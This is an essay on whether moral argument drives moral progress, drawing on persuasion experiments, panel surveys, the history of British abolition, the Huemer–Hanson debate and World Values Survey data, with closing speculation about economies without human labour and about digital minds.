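Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, argue that pessimism about moral reasoning rests partly on weak science. Psychologists once reported that a foul smell or a bitter drink made people's moral judgments harsher, which suggested that people judge by emotion and find reasons afterwards. When other researchers added unpublished studies to the published ones, the effect nearly vanished. Another reason for pessimism is that people condemn kissing between siblings without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kumar and May reply that people can reason without being able to report it, and they cite evidence that people take the risk of harm into account when making such judgments.

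Ethics professors study moral arguments for a living, yet they are no more likely than other academics to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Kumar and May explain this by saying that moral philosophers mostly study public policy, and that skill in argument also helps people to excuse themselves. The first point explains the result for library books better than the result for charity, since Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give far more is among the best known in the field. The only difference researchers have found is that ethicists eat less meat.

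Kumar and May find that several kinds of reasoning change non-ethicists' minds. One is principle reasoning, in which people apply a general rule to a case, or revise the rule when it gives a terrible answer. In one experiment, most participants strongly agreed that in a life-or-death situation we should do whatever saves the most lives, but they became less sure after reading about killing one person so that his organs could save five patients. In other experiments, people who read a philosophical argument for giving to charity pledged slightly more of a possible bonus than people who read nothing or something unrelated.

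Consistency reasoning means treating like cases alike, as when someone who objects to harming dogs concludes that harming pigs is wrong too. Kumar and May think this kind of reasoning helped change attitudes to gay people. Because sexual orientation is fairly easy to hide and gay people are born into every sort of family, many straight people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. They then concluded that nothing was wrong with gay strangers either. This is moral learning in the strict sense, because what they discovered about the friend or relative was evidence against their beliefs about gay people in general.

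Kumar and May also count social proof, which is taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what to do, as a form of reasoning. Before customers at a Stanford café ordered, researchers told some of them that 30 percent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat, and told others that 30 percent are starting to. The customers who heard about the trend ordered slightly more meatless meals. A trend may be evidence that a diet is practical, but following a trend is also what Hanson means by moral fashion. Other people's choices are evidence only if some of those people had their own reasons, and someone who joins a trend rarely knows how many did.

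The best evidence that arguments change what people do comes from the classroom. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. They read an article, could watch a video and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The researchers measured what students bought on campus, which is better than asking them what they ate. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an early report of the results, meat's share of spending fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had studied the ethics of eating it. It did not go back up during the two months of monitoring.

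In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) repeated the exercise with 730 students in three classes, and also showed half of them footage from factory farms. The students again ate less meat. But the original study, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, acknowledges that it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. It could have been the argument, the video or an hour with classmates who were visibly having second thoughts. The video may have contributed to moral learning, since how pigs live bears on whether it is right to eat them, but being swayed by classmates' reactions is closer to following a fashion.

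### Whether adults change their minds

A change of a few percentage points over two months is much smaller than the changes people mean when they talk about moral progress. In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Either people had changed their minds, or those who held the old view had died and younger people who never held it had taken their place, a process sociologists call cohort replacement.

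Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how often adults change their minds for good. They used 183 survey items, mostly questions about attitudes and behaviour, which the survey put to the same people three times at intervals of about two years, between 2006 and 2014. If a woman has really changed her mind, her third answer should resemble her second more than her first. If she has a settled view and her answers vary with her mood or the week's news, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

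expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

where α is a constant, β measures how consistently people answer and φ is the weight of the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means that views are settled, and a φ closer to 1 means that changes last.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. Of the 2,259 people who said in all three surveys whether abortion should be legal after a rape, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If these changes had all been noise, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third survey. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, fewer than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. Lasting change appeared to affect no more than 5 percent of people on any of the 183 questions, and 75 of the questions showed none.

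Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different statistical method and found even stronger support for settled views. They analysed the three groups of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled views fitted better in 71 percent of these sets and lasting change in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. The only three items that favoured lasting change in every group were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, none of which is a moral view.

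Gay rights were the main exception in the 2020 study. Adults' answers to all six questions on the subject changed lastingly. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage in those years, and some Republicans followed, so Kiley and Vaisey think that many people were following politicians. Someone who changes her mind after finding out that her son is gay may have learned something about whether gay marriage is right, while someone who follows a party leader has not, but their survey answers would look the same.

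Longer surveys may catch changes that a four-year window misses. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, cites growing evidence that adults' attitudes change after major life transitions. This evidence counts against the idea that adult views are fixed, but it gives little support to the idea that arguments change them. If people change their minds about families after having children, they may be responding to their new circumstances, as Hanson would expect.

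Small changes can also add up. Suppose 1 percent of adults permanently change their minds every two years, all in the same direction. Opinion would move 20 percentage points in forty years, but a survey that followed people for only a few years would find very few who had changed their minds.

Cohort replacement does not show that arguments have no effect either, because the youngest people in these surveys were 18 and arguments may have persuaded them earlier. A fifteen-year-old who hears both sides of a dispute has fewer settled views to defend than her grandfather and may judge the arguments better, but she may equally copy her friends. On 14 of the questions, people under about 30 showed clearly more lasting change than older people, which suggests that some views are still forming at that age. If most moral learning happens in minds that are still forming, progress needs a supply of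 new minds, and it would matter a good deal whether digital minds go through a formative period or simply stay in service.

### Which side the arguments favour

Arguments that rarely change anyone's mind could still determine which moral views a society ends up holding if they nearly always favor the same side. The researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think they do. In their theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to almost everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position that people can defend on grounds of harm, fairness or liberty therefore has an "argument advantage" and should gain support.

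They tested an earlier version of this in 2019 on 74 issues, using more than 40 years of American polls. According to Stockholm University's summary, positions with better arguments from fairness and harm gained support, and the better the arguments, the faster support grew. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity, so opinion moved quickly. Opinion on euthanasia, which has powerful arguments on both sides, moved more slowly.

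A simple model underlies the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 2,000 liberals and 2,000 conservatives, and that half of each group holds a view the arguments favour. In each round, everyone hears from one random person and, if the two disagree, has a 10 percent chance of switching, except that liberals who already hold the favoured view have only a 5 percent chance of giving it up. In the first round, 50 liberals adopt the view and 25 abandon it, while 50 conservatives switch each way. In the next round, slightly more conservatives adopt the view than abandon it, because they now meet more people who hold it. The conservatives behave like the villagers in the copying model, but the liberals' bias is enough to shift both groups toward the view.

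Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments could support each side of an issue, and compared the answers with changes in international surveys since the 1980s. In the preregistered part of the analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 across ten issues from one group of surveys and 0.54 across fifteen from another. With all the data it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 percent of the variation between issues. Change was also faster in societies where people rely more on arguments about harm and fairness.

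The prediction failed for some opinions. Giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens has one of the largest argument advantages on the list, yet it lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this was because immigration had risen and people worried about its economic effects, which is the kind of change in circumstances that Hanson emphasises. The arguments also favour the view that parents should not beat their children, but across 35 countries the opinion that beating can be justified became somewhat more common.

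A more serious problem is that the researchers asked people about the arguments recently, after most of the change had happened. If people came to accept divorce because they grew richer, they might have thought of good arguments from liberty for it afterwards, and the correlation would look much the same. Greeks and Americans agreed almost perfectly about which arguments fit which side, as did younger and older participants, but they all made these judgments after most of the change.

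An experiment avoids this problem because the argument comes first. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. The Institute for Futures Studies, where both researchers work, reports that arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, whereas more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. This supports the theory's main assumption but doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The evidence from everyday discussion is more mixed. In two large American surveys, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that discussion made little difference among conservatives, but that liberals who frequently discuss politics hold more liberal moral opinions than other liberals. That may just be because strongly liberal people like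 talking about politics.

Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments change public opinion only if people are discussing the question. The British campaign against the slave trade shows how much can depend on that discussion.

### The abolition of the British slave trade

The arguments against slavery were already old when Parliament banned British ships from carrying enslaved Africans across the Atlantic in 1807. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had protested against slavery in 1688. The ban followed a twenty-year campaign and is a favourite example of moral progress through argument, but something besides the arguments has to explain why it came when it did. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Kumar and May quote, observes that the cases against slavery, duelling and footbinding were all well known long before the practices ended.

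In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, one of the other three, travelled from port to port collecting testimony and ships' records. Defenders of the trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy, and Clarkson used the records to show how many sailors died in it. The campaigners printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing hundreds of people packed side by side, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, toured the country with his autobiography. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament. Many of them had learned something that bore directly on whether the trade was right, so this was moral learning, but it took a national organisation to bring it about.

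The campaign then had bad luck. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure. Within a year Britain was at war with revolutionary France, and the uprising of enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had frightened many politicians. Reform of any kind began to look like treason. In 1796 an abolition bill failed in the Commons by four votes. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, complained that enough supporters to pass it had been at the opera instead of voting.

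The House of Commons voted against banning the British slave trade in 1796 and passed a ban in 1807 by 283 votes to 16, although no new moral argument had appeared in between. The abolitionists had made more progress in 1806 by talking less about morality. They backed a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which its supporters presented as a way to weaken the enemy in wartime. The law removed a large part of the trade.

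Historians disagree about how far economic interests explain why Britain turned against slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it did so as the West Indian colonies lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the trade. If Drescher is right, economic interest can't explain why Britain gave up the trade, though it helps explain the delay. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that moral argument could succeed only once wage labour offered an alternative to slavery. Kumar and May reply that a workable alternative is itself part of the reasoning, because it removes the objection that nothing else is possible. That seems right, but somebody has to create the alternative first, and people usually do so for other reasons.

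The historian Christopher Leslie Brown goes further in *Moral Capital* (2006). He thinks the abolition movement might never have happened. Many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it, and Brown credits the American War of Independence with moving some of them to act in the 1780s. Colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves were open to the charge of hypocrisy, and they replied that the British were hypocrites too, having carried many of those slaves across the ocean. After a humiliating defeat, Britons could recover their moral standing by opposing the trade. The war also removed the slaveholders of the American South from the empire. Had they stayed, they and the Caribbean planters would have formed a far stronger lobby, and an attack on slavery might have threatened to break up the empire. On this account, people could have had the same arguments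 against the trade and still kept it for much longer.

Kumar and May compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which can take many years to bear fruit. But the argument for abolition succeeded only after a lost war and a change of tactics in Parliament, so moral argument is hard to rely on by itself. Abolition suggests that campaigners needed the argument to give them a goal to organise around, but that other forces determined when they would win and perhaps whether they would.

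### Persuasion and truth

An argument can change many minds without bringing people closer to the truth. An argument tracks the truth if it would have persuaded fewer people had its conclusion been false. Clarkson's records met this test reasonably well, since he could not have produced them if the sailors had come home healthy. A moving speech fails the test if the speaker would have spoken just as movingly for the other side.

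Strimling's theory predicts which arguments win without reference to whether they are right. Arguments based on fairness beat those based on purity in the model because fairness appeals to more people. A moral realist who calls the result progress therefore needs a further reason to trust what most people find appealing. The theory better supports a claim of progress by antirealists who judge it by what people would endorse on reflection, since an argument that appeals to almost everybody has a fair chance of keeping that appeal when people reflect. They would still have to set aside arguments that win through false claims.

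Suppose a speaker is as likely to be right as wrong, and that she persuades 60 percent of listeners when she is right and 40 percent when she is wrong (the numbers are invented). A listener she persuades should think there is a 60 percent chance that she is right. If practice raises her success rate to 90 percent when she is right and 80 percent when she is wrong, she persuades far more people, but that chance falls to about 53 percent (90 out of 170). So when a speaker becomes more persuasive, the fact that she persuaded someone can become weaker evidence that she is right.

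AI systems are already very good persuaders. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. How deserving a charity is doesn't depend on who asks on its behalf. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. So a society could keep changing its moral views through argument and learn very little, if most of the arguments came from skilled persuaders with aims other than finding the truth.

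### Deliberation or contention

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has studied British abolition, thinks that people who have power over others tend to reason in their own favour, and that nobody beneath them is in a position to correct them. A slaveholder could read the Bible carefully, debate with other slaveholders and come away surer that slavery was right. In her 2014 lecture, Anderson concludes that "pure moral argument" is not enough. She thinks contention corrects this bias. In contention, the people who are harmed, often with allies, press their claims through testimony, petitions, protest and sometimes revolt, which makes the powerful treat them as people who are owed an answer.

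Abolition partly fits this account. Most of the people who campaigned against the slave trade in 1787 had never been slaves, although Equiano and other Black writers took part, and the uprising in Saint-Domingue probably hurt the cause in Parliament at first. The end of slavery itself fits better, because a huge revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped convince British politicians that slavery could not last. Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire in 1833.

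One objection is that Anderson draws a general lesson from very few cases. Another is that some groups have gained protection without pressing a claim themselves. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and laws that preserve land for future generations, though neither group can petition or strike. If progress always needed contention from the victims, these laws would not exist. Defenders of deliberation add that protest and force can serve a bad cause as well as a good one, whereas it is usually at least a little easier to argue for what is true.

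In the example of the practised speaker, one convert is weak evidence that she is right. But if twenty people judge her independently and she convinces them all, the odds that she is right rise to about ten to one, since (90/80)²⁰ is roughly 10.5. This accumulation of small advantages is the best reason to expect free discussion to lead towards the truth over time, but it requires the judgements to be independent. Twenty slaveholders who share an interest in the answer provide little more evidence than one, and they could debate for a century without noticing what was wrong. Anderson's proposal would remedy this, because the people who are harmed have a different interest and know things that the others don't.

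The two views are therefore more compatible than they first seem. Contention brings in the evidence that comfortable people leave out, and deliberation sorts it. Animal cruelty laws show that sympathetic outsiders can sometimes stand in for the victims, but only to a limited extent, since most countries with such laws permit factory farming. Digital minds could also come to depend on outsiders, even though they can talk. If an owner trained a mind never to complain, the harm to it would remain, and other people would have to notice it without being told.

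## What the long historical trend shows

Every country has now outlawed slavery. Luck and tactics may explain why Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and not in 1796, but Michael Huemer thinks slavery was abolished worldwide because it is wrong and people gradually noticed. In his 2016 paper *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that the discovery of moral truths best explains why moral views have moved in the same direction on so many questions and in so many places.

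### Huemer's argument

Huemer uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Most past societies fell far short of it. Medieval authorities executed people for gossiping and for stealing cabbages, and Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting. As late as 1804, the vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over insulting remarks. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

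Huemer thinks beliefs changed along with conduct. Nietzsche and Zola praised war for its own sake, which few respected writers would do today. Genghis Khan would probably have executed someone like Gandhi, whereas the British, according to Huemer, had enough of a conscience to give up India. Britain was also deep in debt by then, so this example is weaker than some of his others.

Huemer argues that the changes don't look like a random walk, because they all express respect for the equal dignity of persons and have gone the same way for centuries in nearly every country. He also rejects explanations that deal with one issue at a time. Lincoln freed slaves partly to win the Civil War, but slavery also ended in countries that had no such war. If slavery ended because industrial economies had less use for slaves, it would be a coincidence that women won the vote, torture fell out of favour and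 democracy spread in the same period. Biological evolution is far too slow to be the cause, and racism in America did not decline in the 1960s because racists started having fewer children than other Americans.

Huemer compares this history with the history of science. Early societies disagreed widely about where the Earth came from (in one Egyptian account, it was the child of Sky and Moisture). They slowly came to agree as people learned of better theories and the evidence for them. If people can also make discoveries about morality, we should expect wide disagreement at first and slow convergence later.

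In any society, some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice a moral error. They usually propose only a small correction, because it is hard to think far outside one's own culture, but others can build on it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not atheists, since he thought atheists had no reason to keep their promises. Once religious toleration was normal, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than they lose, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and because many of them are writers, professors or political leaders. However, influential supporters would help any cause that appeals to writers and professors, whether or not it was right.

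### Hanson's tests

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson asks what else we should see if the world were learning moral truths and people learned rationally, revising their beliefs as probability theory requires. Moral views should then change fastest when people are getting the most new information. People should also learn much more from each other than from their own thoughts, so moral learning might explain the world's average view but not large differences between countries. Finally, beliefs should follow a random walk, but the trend Huemer describes is steady.

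Huemer says the trend he describes sped up in the last two centuries, when far more people could read, publish and argue with strangers. That fits fairly well with learning as the cause, but the world also grew rich in those centuries, so the timing does not favour learning over wealth as an explanation.

The claim about random walks is harder to assess. The idea is that your best forecast of your future belief is your present belief, because if you knew that tomorrow's evidence would make you more confident, you would already have a reason to be more confident today. This sounds odd because we expect learning to move our beliefs in a particular direction.

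Suppose a woman thinks a moral claim is as likely to be true as false. She then receives evidence, perhaps an argument or a friend's testimony, of a kind that supports the correct answer two times in three. If it supports the claim, her confidence in the claim rises to 2/3, and if it opposes the claim, her confidence falls to 1/3. She considers the two outcomes equally likely beforehand, so she expects her later confidence to average 1/2, the same as when she started.

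An observer who knows that the claim is true instead expects her belief to rise. The signal has a 2/3 chance of supporting the claim, so he expects her later belief to average 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. After two independent signals he expects 0.60, and after ten about 0.80. In general, if the claim is true, the expected rise from a signal equals the variance of her possible later beliefs divided by her starting belief. Here that is 1/36 divided by 1/2, or 1/18.

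Hanson's test is therefore weaker than it looks, because a trend alone doesn't refute Huemer. Rational learners can't predict which way their own beliefs will move, but if liberal views are true, their beliefs should on average move towards those views. A historian looking back would then see a trend.

It doesn't confirm his explanation either, because nobody who studies moral history knows the answer, as the observer does. Suppose the signal is worthless because it supports the claim two times in three whether or not the claim is true, but the woman trusts it as before. Her average belief still rises to 0.56. A bias that people mistake for evidence would produce the same trend as real learning.

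Learning from weak evidence should also go wrong fairly often. In the example, after ten signals, about 8 percent of true claims would have less support than they started with. Yet Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. He could reply that all his issues depend on one claim, that people are moral equals, so evidence for it shifts attitudes on all of them together. But then they count as one large success for learning rather than a dozen.

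The trend has also had at least one long reversal. In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, the sceptical speaker points out that European countries had few colonies in 1450 but went on to conquer much of the world. Someone using Huemer's reasoning in 1750 could have looked back on three centuries of steady change and concluded that colonialism was objectively right.

Another difficulty is that people could often see the trend while it was happening. If supporters and opponents of women's suffrage in 1910 could both tell which side was gaining, a perfectly rational opponent should have asked why, and perhaps changed sides early. A slow, predictable change suggests that people were not learning in the ideal way. Huemer can accept this, because his reformers take only small steps. If the evidence justifies a belief of 0.9, people start at 0.5, and each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap, belief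 rises steadily to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70 over three generations. But a culture that adjusted just as slowly to wealth or safety would show the same curve.

### Whether countries are converging

Hanson's test about worldwide learning is the easiest to check against data, because the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. His post *World Value Drift* summarises an analysis of 40 questions put to some 406,000 people in 76 countries. On the whole, countries' values grew further apart. Talhelm (2026) reports in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* that variation between countries rose by 28 percent across all the questions, and that the pattern remained when researchers compared only countries that had taken part in the same survey rounds.

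Values diverged most on questions of individual freedom. Variation in whether people think homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141 percent, and variation in whether children should learn obedience rose by 42 percent. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent round, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

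Hanson reads the results as showing that rich Western countries changed a lot while Asia and Africa mostly stayed where they were. That conflicts with Huemer's claim that the trend affects virtually every country, at least for these questions and these forty years. It also conflicts with Hanson's picture of rational learners, because disagreement grew even though people knew more than ever about the views of foreigners.

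However, these results are less damaging to Huemer than they first appear. The seven questions on which countries diverged most concern sex, divorce, abortion, suicide, euthanasia and the obedience of children, not slavery, torture or conquest. A view that spreads from a few countries to all of them will also increase disagreement before reducing it. In 1850 no country let women vote in national elections, and by 1930 many did, so a survey covering those years would have found countries diverging. Today nearly every country with elections lets women vote.

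Something similar may be happening with homosexuality. On a scale from 0 to 1, its acceptance in Canada rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between 2000 and 2020. It also rose in Hong Kong, from 0.29 to 0.44, but the gap between the two grew by half. Hanson also suspects that elites around the world are closer to the Western trend and that other people tend to follow them eventually. But Pakistan's growing support for obedience doesn't fit the pattern of a slow follower, since it moved against the Western trend.

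Countries' values have often converged for political reasons. Using European surveys from 1990 to 2014, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) found in *Clashing Values* that the formerly communist countries that joined the European Union had moved towards the West's strong emphasis on personal freedom, while a new cultural divide was growing elsewhere in Europe. Poles and Ukrainians could read the same philosophers, so if views follow alliances, pressure, shared institutions and a sense of belonging probably explain much of the change.

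Education might be a better sign of learning. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports White and Muthukrishna's analysis of answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 percent of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans. Russian graduates, for example, were much closer than Russians with little schooling. Income and social status showed no such link, and education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India.

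Huemer could say that educated people have heard more arguments and evidence. Muthukrishna thinks that school systems around the world have Western origins and still pass on Western ways of thinking. On his account, a student in Nairobi may become more individualistic because Western-style schools teach individualism, just as they teach students to sit exams. We can't tell from the survey which of them is right, because no comparable set of countries has schools that grew out of a different tradition.

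### Wealth, safety and self-interest

Hanson argues instead that people's values change when their society gets rich. One of the two main dimensions along which national values differ closely follows average wealth. Rich countries score higher on it at any given time, countries move up it as they grow richer, and countries with unusual jumps in wealth also have unusual jumps in values. Hanson thinks this dimension covers much of what Huemer wants to explain. He also thinks wealth is the cause, because it usually is when something rises with wealth, as television ownership does.

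Huemer discusses a version of this idea, in which a gene makes people liberal when they are comfortable and secure. He objects that aristocrats were the most comfortable people of their time, yet they oppressed everyone else. He adds that humans lived in poor societies for almost their whole history, so genetic instructions specific to rich societies could not have evolved.

The objection about aristocrats is not decisive, because living in a rich society can affect people differently from being rich. Hanson notes that rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. Fertility is much lower in rich countries, yet rich and poor people within a country have about the same number of children. A duke in a poor and violent kingdom might therefore share its harsh values despite his own comfort.

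The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell respond to the other objection in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress*. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Buchanan and Powell suggest that human concern for outsiders similarly depends on conditions, with people becoming suspicious of strangers where life is harsh and more inclusive where it is safe. This response could have evolved without our ancestors living in rich societies, as long as they lived through both dangerous and safer times. Buchanan and Powell add that people may wrongly believe that conditions are harsh, especially if someone in power benefits from the belief, which could explain why bigotry sometimes revives in prosperous countries.

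*Contra Huemer On Morals* suggests more specific causes. If people evolved to avoid strangers and care about purity when disease was common, then sewers and antibiotics would have made them more relaxed about both. Wealth also removes temptations to do wrong. The dialogue's sceptic compares the American South, where slaves could grow cotton at a profit, with the North, where people had no comparable way to profit from slavery. She expects people to start respecting animals once somebody invents cheap artificial meat.

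*Value evolution*, an internet forum post, makes a cruder version of the same argument about slavery. It claims that the northern states were too cold for slavery to pay and that farm machines were about to make it unprofitable in the South. Readers pointed out that machines did not pick most cotton until the mid-twentieth century, and that Britain abolished slavery in its hot sugar colonies decades before the American Civil War. Temptation could still have played a part, since most of the British people who demanded abolition owned no slaves. But this explanation makes it harder to predict which societies will resist reform.

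The survey data support Hanson's explanation only in part. Wealth has been the strongest predictor of which countries have similar values. But most non-Western countries that grew rich did not shift towards personal freedom as Western countries had. Talhelm compares modernisation to water on a seed, because it gives people the means to act on values they already had. The economies of Hong Kong and Canada grew at similar rates, but the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada.

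Talhelm's other main example comes from China, where growing rice once required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, while wheat farmers could manage more independently. He compared provinces on an index of collectivism based on rates of divorce, living alone and three-generation households. Between 1982 and 2020, the correlation between a history of rice farming and collectivism grew from 0.18 to 0.38, although incomes in the rice provinces had grown slightly faster. China has only about thirty provinces, so an increase of this size could be due to chance, and an index of household arrangements is a poor measure of moral views. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that wealth moves every culture in the same direction.

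Self-interest may account for some of what wealth doesn't explain. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them, since most people are more likely to be slaves than slave owners, and subjects than kings. He also argues that prosperous societies suppress violence better and give people more chances to empathise with each other. In his view, neither process tracks moral truth, because evolution gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to whether the moral judgments it leads to are correct. Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, likewise thinks that the historical record fits antirealism better than realism.

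Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has an answer to Huemer, but only for one influential kind of moral realism. If moral truths are truths about what rational self-interest requires, as some theories hold, people could have been learning about morality by pursuing their interests intelligently.

Huemer trusts liberal views partly because they oppose the biases we would expect from evolution and culture, such as the belief that one's own group is superior. This is one of his stronger points, but Cofnas's explanation also gives a reason to doubt it. People outside the group considered superior have an obvious interest in denying its superiority, and they were the majority for most of history.

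### Why past progress may not continue

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill agree that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved, but they consider this weak evidence that people will eventually find the right values. One reason is that people judge the past by whatever values they have ended up with, a problem that Schwitzgebel's model illustrates.

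*Value evolution* turns this point into a challenge to describe a scenario in which a whole society believes for a century that an earlier people had better values, yet does not adopt them. One reader answered that for most of history people did think values were decaying, as in the ancient Greek myth of a golden age. Another replied that those people mostly accused themselves of failing to live up to the old standards, which they still shared. The challenge therefore seems to remain unmet for basic values, though people can recognise a decline in their conduct.

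Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe three ways liberal values could have spread without any reliable tendency towards the truth. One is historical accident. If China had had the first industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be far more authoritarian. In that case, the steady trend in a hundred countries would be the result of a single event, and the number of countries would be little evidence that values tend towards the truth.

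Liberal societies may also have done better economically in the industrial age. Or countries may have adopted similar values to avoid wars and trade more easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of pressure that changed what people sincerely believed. Polygamy was a central practice of the Mormon Church until the American government pressed the Church to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation that it should. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pushed many countries to give up the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after military defeat.

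Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that the record is as good as it looks, because people notice moral improvements more readily than moral losses. Mentioning a loss can even be taboo, since it means defending a view that most people now reject. They use total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of wellbeing, as an example of another perspective. On that theory, the shift to small families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. They also mention mass imprisonment and excessive caution about new medicines as possible losses.

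Their clearest example is factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and by 2025 was slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer's list omits it, though one doesn't have to be a utilitarian to find it troubling. More people may care about cruelty to animals than in 1900, but people also inflict far more of it, which an account of moral progress based only on attitudes would miss.

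Moorhouse and MacAskill, like Anderson, credit much past progress to protest by the people who were harmed. Even if protest reliably led to progress, chickens and people who don't yet exist can't protest. On some views, though, it matters a great deal whether happy people come to exist.

### Progress without moral truths

Huemer and several of his critics treat the historical trend as evidence for or against moral realism. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer separates the question of moral progress from that of realism. He thinks that progress is real but that realism cannot explain it. He explains it by institutions that let a society preserve its moral improvements, pass them on and add to them.

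For example, people tired of seeing relatives disappear might adopt a rule that police must bring prisoners before a judge. Lawyers write it down, courts apply it to new cases, and the next generation inherits it without first suffering the same abuses. People can then notice the next problem, such as judges who take bribes. Improvements to law accumulate much as improvements to ships or bridges do, and nobody needs to know any moral fact beyond what people want from their laws.

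This makes the trend easier to explain, because Sauer can accept that self-interest and wealth caused some of it and still call it progress. But the rule counts as an improvement only by some standard, such as what the people who live under it would endorse on reflection. Institutions can also preserve bad rules, such as slave codes, which were written down, enforced and refined over generations. So this kind of progress needs institutions that let people harmed by a rule get it changed, which again raises the question of who has the power to change rules.

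### When human labour has no economic value

If machines came to do every job more cheaply than people, some of these causes would stop working or change direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a trend that depended on the economic success of liberal societies need not continue. Those societies probably gained an advantage from educating their people and letting them choose their work, and that advantage would disappear if nobody needed human workers.

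The self-interest that Cofnas describes would still lead ordinary people to prefer rules that protect them, but that preference would have less effect. In the past, rulers had to listen because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Contra Huemer On Morals* suggests that democracy grew partly because guns made any ordinary man a useful soldier, whereas war had once depended on highly trained knights. If machines do the fighting and the work, a ruler has less to fear from a mutiny or a strike. Digital workers could in principle have the same leverage, but only if they could refuse to work and their owners could not easily replace them.

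Wealth might continue to affect values, but differently for different groups. People who own shares in the machines could become richer and safer than anyone has ever been, and if Hanson or Buchanan and Powell are right, that should keep them liberal. Digital minds that earn only enough to pay for their hardware would live in conditions closer to the scarcity that went with harsher values. An emulation might respond to scarcity as a human does, but it is much less clear that a trained system would, because it has no evolved response to hunger or disease.

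Pressure to conform could last as long as separate powers trade with or threaten each other. It would pull values towards those of the strongest powers, whatever those were. If the trend was a historical accident, it gives no reason to expect values to move in any particular direction.

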